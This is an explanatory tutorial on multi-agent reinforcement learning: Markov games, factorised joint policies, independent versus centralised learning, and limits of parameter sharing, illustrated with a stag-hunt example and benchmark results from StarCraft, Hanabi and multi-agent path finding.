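# Factorised policies and independent learners in Markov games

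## Markov games, policies and observations

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots or game-playing programs, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it perceives, and adjusts it according to the rewards it receives. Usually each agent has its own policy and chooses without knowing what the others are choosing at that moment. The team's behaviour is then factorised, meaning that the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. In many systems the agents also learn separately, each treating the others as part of its environment.

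Teams of this kind coordinate well on some tasks and badly on others. A failure may come from the product form, from agents being exact copies of one another, from the learning process, or from information the agents lack. These causes are easy to confuse without a precise model of the task. The standard model is the Markov game.

### The model

A Markov game has a set of agents, numbered 1 to n, and a set of states, each of which describes the whole situation at one moment. Each agent i has a set of available actions. At every step all the agents act at once, and their choices form a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agents take joint action a in state s. Each agent i has a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), which may differ between agents. The game also has a probability distribution over starting states and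 a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Markov games are named after the Markov property, which means that earlier events don't help predict what comes next once the current state and joint action are known. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of single-agent reinforcement learning. If there is only one state, the agents play the same game repeatedly.

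Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and game theorists still call it a stochastic game. His games had two players with opposed interests and, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry notes, some chance of ending at every step. Littman brought the model to machine learning in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) and pointed out that the discount factor γ can be read in the same way, as the probability that play continues after the current move.

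An agent's value is its expected discounted reward. If play starts in state s and agent i receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its value is

Vᵢ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The expectation E averages over the randomness in the transitions and in the agents' choices, so it depends on every agent's policy, including those that agent i does not control.

### Two hunters and a stag

Two hunters are on a field with two places, left and right. At each step, each hunter either stays or switches sides, and both move at the same time. If they end up on the same side, they catch a stag and each receives a reward of 1. Otherwise, each receives 0. A new stag is available at every step, and the hunt goes on indefinitely.

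This is a Markov game with two agents, two actions per agent, and four states: both left, both right, and the two arrangements with the hunters on opposite sides. A separate coin toss sets each hunter's starting side. Moves always succeed, so the joint action determines the next state. With γ = 0.9, a pair that catches a stag at every step has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A pair that gets no reward at the first step but catches a stag at every later step has a value of 9.

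In the basic version, the hunters see which side each of them is on before every move. Neither sees what the other is about to do, and they cannot talk. Not knowing the partner's next move matters most when the hunters are on different sides, because exactly one of them must then switch. If both stay or both switch, they remain apart.

The hunters always receive the same reward, so they are playing a common-payoff game. In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards add up to zero at every step, so with two players, one gains what the other loses. Littman's zero-sum test case was a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. A general-sum game places no restriction on how the rewards relate, so the agents' interests can range from near-agreement to outright conflict.

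The same task can be more than one of these types of game, depending on how rewards are assigned. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates this with level-based foraging, in which agents move around a simulated grid and collect items, some of which take more than one agent to lift. If every agent receives +1 whenever anyone collects an item, the game is common-payoff. If only the agents that helped collect the item receive the +1, the game is general-sum, and an agent may do better by reaching an item first than by helping elsewhere.

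### Policies

Agent i's policy πᵢ gives the probability of each of its actions in each situation it can distinguish. The policy is deterministic if it puts probability 1 on one action in each situation, for example "switch when the partner is on the other side, otherwise stay". A hunter who switches with probability 0.3 in every situation has a stochastic policy.

A joint policy gives the probability of every combination of actions. For the hunters that means four numbers in each state, one for each pairing of stay and switch. When the agents draw their actions independently, the joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

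π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s).

If two hunters each switch independently with probability 0.3, the probability that exactly one switches is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A general joint policy need not factorise this way, because it can correlate the agents' choices.

Usage of "joint policy" varies. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the term for a collection of separate policies, one per agent, which makes the product form part of the definition. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, call such a collection a product policy and use "general correlated policy" for the wider class. The wider sense of "joint policy" is more useful here because it lets us ask what the product form excludes.

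### What the agents observe

So far the agents have seen the state itself. To describe agents that see less, the model needs an observation function for each agent, which gives the probability Oᵢ(oᵢ | a, s′) that agent i observes oᵢ after joint action a leads to state s′. The agent's observation space is the set of observations it can receive, and its policy can respond only to differences in what it observes.

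Under full observation, every agent sees the state. This is the case in the basic hunt, where moves always succeed, so a hunter who remembers the previous positions can also work out what the partner just did. Partial observation covers any case where agents see less than this. Albrecht and colleagues list several common forms: robots with noisy sensors, agents that see only the squares around them, and soccer robots that see the whole pitch but have to guess from the ball's path whether a teammate meant to pass. Messages between agents can also be treated as observations, which may arrive garbled or not at all.

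A common-payoff game with partial observation is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines it as a planning problem for agents that each act on their own observations, and contrasts it with earlier models in which all agents have the same information. The paper also identifies an intermediate case, in which the agents' combined observations reveal the state, though any single agent need not know it. For example, two hunters who each saw only their own side would together know where everyone stood, but neither alone would know whether they were apart.

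Planning becomes much harder when agents lose shared information, even though their interests coincide. With full observation, a planner can treat a common-payoff team as one agent whose actions are the joint actions, solve the resulting MDP by standard methods, and give each agent its part of the solution. This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP, although the number of joint actions may be very large. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for Dec-POMDPs with a fixed number of steps, even when there are only two agents. This is a worst-case result, so small tasks such as the hunters' problem with hidden partners may still be easy to solve.

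### Policies with and without memory

A memoryless policy, also called "reactive" or "Markov", uses only the current observation. A history-based policy may use everything the agent has observed so far, and often its past actions too. In game theory, "policy" without a qualifier usually has the broader meaning. In the lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024), for example, a policy can depend on the whole history of play, and memoryless policies are a special case.

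When agents see the full state, they don't need the history to predict how the environment will change next, but they may need it to predict what the other agents will do. For example, tit-for-tat, in which a player in a repeated game copies the opponent's last move, requires a memory of one step even though the game has only one state.

When agents observe only part of the state, memory can also supply information missing from the current observation. In the foraging game, an agent with a narrow field of view may have passed an item a few steps ago. The current observation no longer contains the item, so a memoryless policy cannot send the agent back for it, while a history-based policy can. Amato notes that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than history-based ones in such settings, although they do well when the history contains nothing useful. Learning systems often use a recurrent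 neural network for memory, which carries a summary of the history from one step to the next.

Using memory greatly increases the number of possible policies, even in the hunt. A hunter who sees only their own side has two possible observations and two actions, so there are four deterministic memoryless policies. Over three steps, the same hunter can meet 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different observation histories, and a history-based policy must assign an action to each. Each hunter therefore has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, deterministic policies, and the pair has more than 268 million combinations.

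Rewards drive learning, but a policy in these models takes them as input only if the observation includes them. For example, a hunter who cannot see their partner learns where the partner is by noticing that a stag has fallen, so a correct model of the hunter must include the catch in the observation space.

### Best responses and Nash equilibria

In an MDP with a single agent, the aim is to find the policy with the highest value. With several agents, saying that each one maximises its own value does not define a problem, because the value of one agent's policy depends on what the others do. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, an essay from the UoE Agents group at the University of Edinburgh, criticises papers that give only this objective, since it provides no way to tell whether a proposed policy is a solution.

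An agent's problem becomes definite once the other agents' policies are fixed, because the others then behave like any other source of chance in the environment. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) average the transition probabilities and the costs or rewards over the others' action probabilities to get an ordinary MDP for one agent. An optimal policy in that MDP is a best response. Song and colleagues note that if the others' policies are memoryless, a memoryless best response always exists.

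Suppose one hunter switches sides with probability 0.3 at every step, wherever the partner stands. If the two are apart, the partner meets this hunter with probability 0.3 by staying and 0.7 by switching. If they are together, the probabilities are 0.7 for staying and 0.3 for switching. The partner's best response is therefore to switch when apart and stay when together. This policy catches a stag with probability 0.7 at every step and has a value of 7.

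A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. No agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Albrecht and colleagues give a small common-payoff example, in which two agents each choose A or B once and both receive the number in the table:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
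| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0 | 10 |

A single step of the hunt has the same payoff structure, with A as "finish on the left", B as "finish on the right" and a reward of 1 instead of 10. The game in the table has three equilibria. In two of them, both agents choose the same action, either A or B, and each receives 10. In the third, each agent chooses A or B with equal probability. Each then receives 5 on average, and neither can improve on this by changing its policy alone, because A and B earn the same average reward against such a partner.

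An equilibrium can therefore fall short of the best outcome, even when the agents have no conflict of interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a general-sum game, the only equilibrium is also worse for both players than another outcome, but that is because each player gains by defecting if the other cooperates. The coin-tossers would have no such incentive to deviate if both chose A. To get there, however, they would have to change their policies at the same time, and an equilibrium rules out only gains that one agent can make alone.

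## Why each agent gets its own policy

A single controller that chose both hunters' moves would avoid the coin-tossers' difficulty. It would treat the four pairings of stay and switch as four actions and, whenever the hunters were apart, would move exactly one of them. Most multi-agent systems nonetheless give each agent its own policy, for practical reasons. How widely those reasons apply depends on whether "independent" refers to separate execution, separate learning or separate parameters.

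### Three kinds of independence

Under separate execution, each agent draws its action given its own observation, without knowing the others' actions, so the joint policy is the product of the agents' individual policies. Under separate learning, each agent updates its policy using only its own observations, actions and rewards. With separate parameters, each agent has its own table or neural network, so training one agent doesn't change the others' policies.

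Independent Q-learning has all three properties. In Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, an agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. After each step it adjusts the entry it has just used. In the independent version, every agent i does this with its own table:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α[rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)].

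Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the agent's own actions a′, and α is a small step size. The other agents do not appear in the formula, so their moves affect the update only through the reward and the next state.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another single-agent method, trains two neural networks. The actor is the policy itself, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. If an action leads to more reward than the critic expected, it has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. PPO also limits the size of each update. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and A is its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

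min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearer end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a good action that had probability 0.5 brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6.

An agent needs its critic only during training, so a team that trains in a simulator can give its critics information that the agents will lack later, such as the full state. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) uses the name MAPPO for PPO with central information in the critic, and IPPO, or independent PPO, for the version whose critic receives only the agent's own observation. In both, each agent chooses its actions from its own observation during execution.

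IPPO and MAPPO agents usually share parameters. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) tested IPPO with one actor and one critic, which all the agents shared and which learned from everyone's experience. Strictly speaking, these agents are not independent learners, because one agent's experience changes every agent's policy. Only the inputs to their networks are separate. Yu and colleagues also trained a version of MAPPO in which each agent had its own networks, so the agents had separate parameters but still did not learn separately.

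Agents can also learn separately without choosing their actions independently. Suppose two hunters each keep their own Q-table, but one announces its move before the other chooses, and the second hunter's observation includes the announcement. Each learns alone, but in a given state the second hunter's choice depends on the first's, so the joint policy need not be a product of independent policies. If the pair were instead trained with a critic that receives both hunters' histories, only their parameters would be separate.

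| | Separate execution | Separate learning | Separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | yes | yes | yes |
| IPPO with shared networks | yes | inputs only | no |
| MAPPO with shared networks | yes | no | no |
| MAPPO with separate networks | yes | no | yes |
| Hunters with an announced move | no | yes | yes |
| One central controller | no | no | no |

### Reasons for separate policies

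The usual argument starts with how quickly the number of joint actions grows as agents are added. Herrmann and Abel use the foraging game with three robots as an example in their University of Edinburgh lecture slides, *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each robot has six actions: four moves, collecting an item and doing nothing. A central controller must choose among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions, while three separate policies choose among six actions each. With five robots, the controller must choose among 7,776 joint actions, while each separate policy still chooses among six.

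Albrecht and colleagues show the effect in a small experiment. Two agents on an 11-by-11 grid had to collect one item that either could lift alone and another that needed both. Over 50 training runs, independent Q-learning improved faster than a central Q-learner, which had 36 joint actions to try in each state, compared with six for each independent learner. Both methods eventually found the best joint policy, which takes 13 steps.

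The saving is limited because each added robot also increases the number of states, which include every robot's position. Two robots on that grid can occupy up to 14,641 combinations of squares, and three up to about 1.8 million. If every agent observes the full state, each independent Q-table must cover all of them. Adding agents doesn't always increase the number of joint actions, however. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a power plant with 1,000 control variables that can each take k values. There are k¹⁰⁰⁰ joint settings however many agents divide up the variables, although each agent has fewer settings to consider when more agents share them.

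Another reason is that the agents may be unable to communicate at run time. A central controller must collect every agent's observations and send actions back, which is impractical for cars that would have to exchange camera data in real time. This argument is strongest when agents observe different things, because under full observation each agent can run its own copy of a deterministic central policy and carry out its part of the joint action without exchanging messages.

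Separate policies also let designers reuse single-agent algorithms. A central controller can use them too, but it needs a single reward to maximise. In a common-payoff game, the agents already share one. In a general-sum game, adding up the rewards makes the controller maximise the total, and Albrecht and colleagues note that there may be no way of combining the rewards that leads to an equilibrium. Independent learners can each keep their own reward, but they lose the usual convergence guarantees because the other agents keep changing as they learn.

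These arguments mainly support separate execution. Agents that can train together in a simulator don't need to learn separately. MAPPO's critic, for example, estimates the value of a state without listing the joint actions. Agents must learn separately when nobody can train them together, as with competing traders in a financial market.

### StarCraft and Hanabi

Researchers have compared separate and shared learning since Ming Tan's 1993 experiments with simulated hunters. Much of the later evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in AI.

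Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained IPPO on 16 SMAC maps, with light tuning for each. On three difficult maps it clearly beat QMIX, a centrally trained method in which each agent learns values for its own actions and an extra network combines them into an estimate for the team. IPPO also beat the MAPPO results that another group had reported. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tried giving the critic the full state, which made performance substantially worse on a selection of hard maps.

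PPO's clipping, which limits policy changes, seems to have been important. IPPO performed poorly on all six maps where the researchers removed it, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for its absence. They suggest that clipping protects agents from some of the instability that arises when all of them learn at once.

IPPO's large lead over MAPPO did not last. Yu and colleagues tuned both methods and ran them on 23 SMAC maps with six random seeds each. The table gives median win rates (%) on the three maps where IPPO had done so well. The 2021 MAPPO figures are for the better of two forms of critic input.

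| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | MAPPO with separate networks, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 | 82.2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 37.8 |

On the last two maps, IPPO's results varied between seeds by far more than the few points that separate it from MAPPO in the 2021 results. The critic's input may explain some of MAPPO's earlier weakness. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did worse on harder maps when its critic received only SMAC's global state, which left out details such as which actions an agent had available. MAPPO kept a clear advantage on one map, where 27 marines face 30, winning 93.8% of games compared with 69.5% for IPPO.

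Separate parameters made a much bigger difference than separate critics. On the StarCraft map MMM2, MAPPO won 90.6% of games with shared networks and 13.0% with separate ones. Sharing also trains one network on every agent's data, so this comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from the extra data or from identical policies. Either way, IPPO's success in StarCraft is weak evidence that agents sharing nothing would do well. Sharing also has drawbacks when agents need to behave differently, as the next section explains.

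Results differed in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players stack cards in order and can see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards during training. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 out of 25 and MAPPO 23.89. MAPPO led by 0.5 points with three players, 1.1 with four and 2.3 with five. Central information in training therefore seems more valuable when more of the relevant information is hidden or when there are more partners to track, but the experiment varied both together.

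### Cooperative, competitive and mixed tasks

SMAC and Hanabi are common-payoff games. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) covered a wider range of games, with four tasks from PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments. The experiments used five random seeds and each algorithm's default settings. The independent methods included PPO and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

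In a cooperative version of Space Invaders where both players could see everything, DQN did well, although MAPPO scored highest. The other cooperative task, Simple Reference, required communication because each agent's target was known only to its partner. Independent methods without memory did worse there than the centrally trained ones, but DQN with a recurrent network caught up. Plain DQN had done worse largely because it lacked information that memory could partly supply.

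For the competitive task, the trained agents played one another at Pong. Only DQN and a method that models its opponent won more than half their games, with DQN a close second. The agents shared a network, and most of the algorithms performed poorly until the input included a label for which paddle the agent controlled.

Independent learning did worst in Simple Tag, where three slow predators chase a faster prey. Predators trained with DQN or PPO did not learn to trap the prey together, while MAPPO's predators scored much higher. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of shared parameters, but MAPPO's agents did not share parameters in this task either. A central critic was not enough to match MAPPO, because MADDPG also has one and did only slightly better than DQN. The methods were not tuned, so some of these differences may come from their default settings.

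### Policies that barely use observations

A high SMAC score may be weak evidence that agents respond well to one another. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity. These open-loop policies cannot react to anything that happens in the battle, yet on several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, open-loop MAPPO did as well as MAPPO with normal observations. On all but four maps, at least one of open-loop MAPPO and open-loop QMIX learned a good policy.

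This was possible because each SMAC map always started the same way and had little randomness afterwards, so a team could repeat a memorised sequence of actions. If the hunters always started on the same side, they could do the same by both staying put, for a value of 10. With their usual random starts, no open-loop plan can average more than 5, because the hunters start apart half the time and cannot tell when they have.

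The four maps where open-loop learning failed include corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the three on which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues based their main claim. So the criticism weakens the case for SMAC as a general test of coordination, but it does not explain away IPPO's best results.

Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, which randomises each team's units and starting positions and gives units more realistic sight and attack ranges. Open-loop policies failed on every map. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, so giving the critic central information still brought little benefit, at least over 10 million training steps and three seeds. QMIX generally did somewhat better than either.

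Even on the new maps, agents had most of the information they needed, so the researchers added a harder version in which only the first unit to spot an enemy could be sure of seeing it afterwards. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps when the other units could see the enemy too, but struggled when they could not. Both methods had central information during training, but it could not make up for the information the agents lacked during the battle.

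### Critics and unfamiliar teammates

Theory gives some reason to expect independent and central critics to perform similarly. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Lyu and colleagues on critics that use the agents' histories. On average, a central critic updates the policies in the same direction as separate critics do, but with more random variation. The result assumes that the critics are accurate. In practice, central information may make accurate estimates easier to learn, so central critics can still perform better in experiments.

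In their own study, McAlinden and colleagues used centralised training and investigated what information the critic should receive. The agents in training had to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates they did not control, whose number and behaviour varied between episodes. One type of critic received only the histories of the agents in training, while the other also received the teammates' histories. The policies did not receive the teammates' histories in either case.

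The simplest example has two agents in training and four others. Each chooses 0 or 1, and the team scores only if all six match. In each episode the four others either mostly choose 0 or mostly choose 1, so the team's reward depends heavily on which kind of teammates the pair gets. A critic can account for this if it receives the kind of teammates as an input. That input cut the variance of the advantage estimate for choosing 0 from 0.221 to 0.124 when the pair usually chose 0, but raised it when the pair usually chose 1.

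In experiments on this game, a grid-based stag hunt, and a SMAC battle, the better-informed critic did at least as well as the other, and often better. Both critics were central, so the experiments do not show how either would compare with fully independent learning. Execution was also not always separate. In the six-agent example, the pair in training always chose the same action, 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, and two independent policies cannot produce this joint distribution.

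It is unclear whether central training is generally worth the extra effort. IPPO has roughly matched MAPPO on most StarCraft maps, but MAPPO has done better in larger Hanabi games and in the predator chase. Most of the IPPO results also come from agents that share parameters, so they are weak evidence about agents that learn entirely alone.

### Scores and equilibria

A team can score well without having reached an equilibrium. To test for one, a researcher would have to find each agent's best response to the others and check whether it earns more than the agent's current policy. This is often impractical in complex games, so researchers usually track average rewards during training instead. Albrecht and colleagues warn that these rewards can level off even when the policies are not a solution of the game.

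In the hunters' game, a pair of policies can have a higher value than an equilibrium without being one. If one hunter switches with probability 0.3 and the partner plays a best response, the value is 7, but they are not in equilibrium because the first hunter could raise it to 10 by always staying put. If both hunters toss coins, they are in equilibrium with a value of 5.

In a common-payoff game, agents that reach the highest possible score are in equilibrium, because none of them can improve on it. MAPPO's 100% median win rate on the corridor map is close to the highest possible score, if only winning counts. A win rate of 84% could mean that one agent has more to learn, that the agents are stuck in a poor equilibrium, or that no team could do better. Scores in competitive games are even harder to interpret. DQN won most of its Pong games against the other programs in the study, but an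 opponent trained specifically to beat it might win every time.

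## Which joint behaviours a product of policies can express

Two hunters with separate policies can do exactly what a central controller does and catch a stag at every step, whereas two hunters who toss coins catch one only half the time. Suppose the controller moves only the first hunter when the two are apart, and moves neither when they are together. The first hunter can follow the rule "switch when apart, otherwise stay", and the second can always stay put.

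This works because the controller is deterministic. A controller that chose at random which hunter should move would perform just as well, but two independent policies could not reproduce its behaviour.

### Deterministic joint policies

If every agent sees the state, every deterministic joint policy is a product of individual policies. Such a joint policy assigns one joint action f(s) = (f₁(s), …, fₙ(s)) to each state s, and agent i can take its part, fᵢ(s), with probability 1. The product π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s) is then 1 for f(s) and 0 for every other joint action, because any action aᵢ ≠ fᵢ(s) makes its factor 0.

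*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2001) shows that a fully observed common-payoff game always has an optimal factorised policy, however many agents it has. With full observation, the team's task is an MDP, and every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. Because this joint policy is deterministic, it can be factorised into one policy per agent.

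The argument requires full observation, because fᵢ(s) may depend on any detail of the state. It also assumes that all agents take their parts from the same joint policy. The controller could equally well move the second hunter instead of the first. If each hunter expects the other to move, they stay apart forever. They need a convention, a fixed choice among equally good joint behaviours that agents can follow without observing each other. In games with conflicting interests, there may be no joint policy that is best for everyone, and opponents may exploit a predictable agent.

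### Vodka with pickles, milk with cereal

Suppose the hunters are apart and want to choose at random which one of them switches. The first switches with probability p and the second with probability q. For each hunter to sometimes be the only one who switches, p and q must both lie strictly between 0 and 1. But then there is a positive probability, pq, that both switch, and a positive probability, (1 − p)(1 − q), that both stay. In general, if a product of policies gives positive probability to two joint actions, it also does so for every joint action formed by taking each agent's action from one or the other.

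Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. A joint distribution over the hunters' four pairs of actions has three free parameters, since the probabilities must add up to 1, while a product of policies has only two, p and q. For five agents with two actions each, a joint distribution has 31 free parameters and a product has 5.

Peshkin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a meal. One policy chooses the drink, vodka or milk, and another chooses the food, pickles or cereal. The ideal diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If the two policies keep these frequencies but draw independently, they serve the wrong combination 9% + 9% = 18% of the time:

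| Meal | Ideal | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Vodka and pickles | 10% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Milk and cereal | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Vodka and cereal | 0% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Milk and pickles | 0% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |

The example doesn't contradict the result about optimal policies, because it assumes that the diner wants variety. A reward that depends only on the current state and meal cannot represent this preference, because some single meal would always be at least as good as any mixture. If the state included the recent menu, the reward could favour variety, and a deterministic policy, which does factorise, could serve vodka and pickles at every tenth meal. This policy would lack only unpredictability, which matters to a team facing an opponent but probably not to a diner.

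### The closest product

The size of the mismatch can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a target distribution P and an approximation Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/Q(a)],

where the sum runs over joint actions. It is zero only if P and Q are the same, and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. The calculation also needs the entropy H(A) = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a), which measures how unpredictable a choice is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

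Let Q be a product Q₁ × … × Qₙ, and let Pᵢ be the target's marginal for agent i, meaning the frequencies of that agent's actions when the others are ignored. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

D(P‖Q) = −H(A) − Σᵢ Σ Pᵢ(aᵢ) log₂ Qᵢ(aᵢ).

For each agent, −Σ Pᵢ(aᵢ) log₂ Qᵢ(aᵢ) equals H(Aᵢ) + D(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ). Substituting this gives

D(P‖Q) = [Σᵢ H(Aᵢ) − H(A)] + Σᵢ D(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ).

Only the last sum depends on Q, and it is zero when every Qᵢ equals Pᵢ, so the closest product is the product of the marginals. The part in square brackets, called the total correlation, remains however well the agents learn. It is zero exactly when the target is itself a product.

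In the meal example, the drink and the food each have an entropy of 0.469 bits, and so does the whole meal, because the drink determines the food. The total correlation is therefore 0.469 + 0.469 − 0.469 = 0.469 bits. For a fair choice between two opposite pairs, such as which hunter moves, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

Which product is closest depends on the direction of the divergence. If we minimise D(Q‖P) instead, any product that sometimes serves vodka with cereal has an infinite divergence, because the target never does. The best product then serves milk and cereal at every meal, which avoids mistakes but loses all variety, and its divergence is only 0.152 bits. This solution would be good enough for a team trained on rewards, while training a team to copy an expert usually pushes it towards the product of marginals.

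### Copying an expert team

*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk et al., 2026) shows how this causes problems in multi-agent path finding, where agents on a grid must reach their own goals without colliding. Many learned systems for this task imitate an expert planner. Training penalises each agent's policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. With enough data and capacity, each policy converges to the expert's marginal distribution over that agent's actions, given what the agent knows.

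The paper extends the calculation above to agents with different information. If X is everything the agents know together, Xᵢ is what agent i knows, and X₋ᵢ is what the others know, the smallest possible divergence from the expert is

TC(A | X) + Σᵢ I(Aᵢ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ).

The first term is the average total correlation that remains once X is known. It is the part of the gap caused by the product form, and it vanishes if the expert's actions are independent given X. The second term is the part caused by missing information. In it, I stands for mutual information, and each part measures how much the other agents' information would improve a prediction of agent i's expert action. This term vanishes if all the agents know the same things.

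The experiment that isolates the first term uses a narrow corridor with one side cell, where two agents start at opposite ends and have to swap places. In one expert demonstration the first agent steps aside, and in the other the second does. The demonstrations share a single state in which either solution is still possible. In that state, one agent should move while the other waits, because they stall if both wait and collide if both move.

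The team trained several systems on these two demonstrations, with five training runs each, and drew 1,000 joint actions per run at the shared state. LC-MAPF, MAGAT+ and HMAGAT are existing systems in which agents exchange messages but then draw their actions independently. DMM is the paper's own method. The table shows percentages of joint actions:

| System | One moves, one waits | Both wait | Both move |
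|---|---|---|---|
| LC-MAPF | 49.9 | 22.7 | 27.4 |
| MAGAT+ | 49.5 | 23.5 | 26.9 |
| HMAGAT | 50.3 | 22.5 | 27.1 |
| DMM | 94.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The first three systems had learned the marginals almost perfectly but still failed half the time. Choosing the more likely action instead of sampling would not have helped. On these averages, each agent was slightly more likely to move than to wait, so both would have moved and collided.

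DMM agents also exchange messages, but the messages include random choices. Each agent starts with random preferences over its actions, called an intent, and sends them to its neighbours. In each of four rounds, it draws a tentative action based on the messages it has received and shifts its intent towards that action. After the last round, it takes the action it prefers most. The agents can therefore react to each other's random choices before they act. With 12 rounds instead of four, 99.9% of joint actions were valid.

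This coordination depended on expert hints during training as well as on the messages. The researchers often replaced an agent's tentative action with the expert's. When they phased these hints out completely, DMM's success fell to about 50%, the same as for the other systems.

The corridor is deliberately hard because the expert has no convention for which agent steps aside. If the same agent stepped aside in both demonstrations, the total correlation would be zero and independent policies could copy the expert exactly. Independent draws did less harm on larger maps. LC-MAPF solved 93.8% of warehouse tasks with 192 agents and 80.5% of city-map tasks with 256. DMM solved 100% and 92.2%, but it had been trained further by reinforcement learning, which may account for part of the difference.

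### Identical agents

Parameter sharing, which gives all agents copies of one policy, adds another restriction. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies it with the XOR game. Two agents with nothing to observe each choose one of two actions, once. Both receive 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match.

If both agents follow the same policy and choose the first action with probability α, their actions differ with probability

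α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α).

This is at most 0.5, reached at α = 0.5. Separate policies can reach 1, because one agent can always choose the first action and the other always the second. The joint policy is a product in both cases, but the shared policy can't reach 1 because its factors have to be equal. Fu and colleagues also argue that policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities to raise the average reward, can find such a solution when the agents have separate policies.

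The loss grows quickly with more agents. Suppose n agents choose among n actions and score only if all their choices differ. If copies choose the actions with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, they succeed with probability n! × p₁ × … × pₙ. The maximum is n!/nⁿ, reached when every probability equals 1/n. The best success rate is therefore 22% for three copies and 3.8% for five, while separate policies can succeed every time.

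Whether copies can coordinate reliably can depend on how the designer labels the actions. Hunters who are apart and choose between "stay" and "switch" are playing the XOR game, so copies that see the same thing catch a stag at most half the time. If the actions were "go left" and "go right", both copies could go left.

Value decomposition methods, a family that includes QMIX, require the best joint actions to be exactly the combinations of the actions that each agent values most. Fu and colleagues prove that such values cannot represent the rewards of the XOR game, even if the agents don't share parameters. For both winning pairs to count as best, each agent would have to value its two actions equally, and then the losing pairs would count as best too. Agents with separate values can still win every time if they happen to prefer different actions.

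### Labels for agents

Agents can share a network without being identical if the network also receives a label for the agent it is controlling. The parameters are then shared, but the policies can differ. Fu and colleagues compared this arrangement with unlabelled sharing and with separate networks on StarCraft maps. These are median win rates (%) over six seeds:

| Map | Shared, no label | Shared, with label | Separate networks |
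|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 35.3 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 42.3 | 84.4 | 37.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 79.9 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
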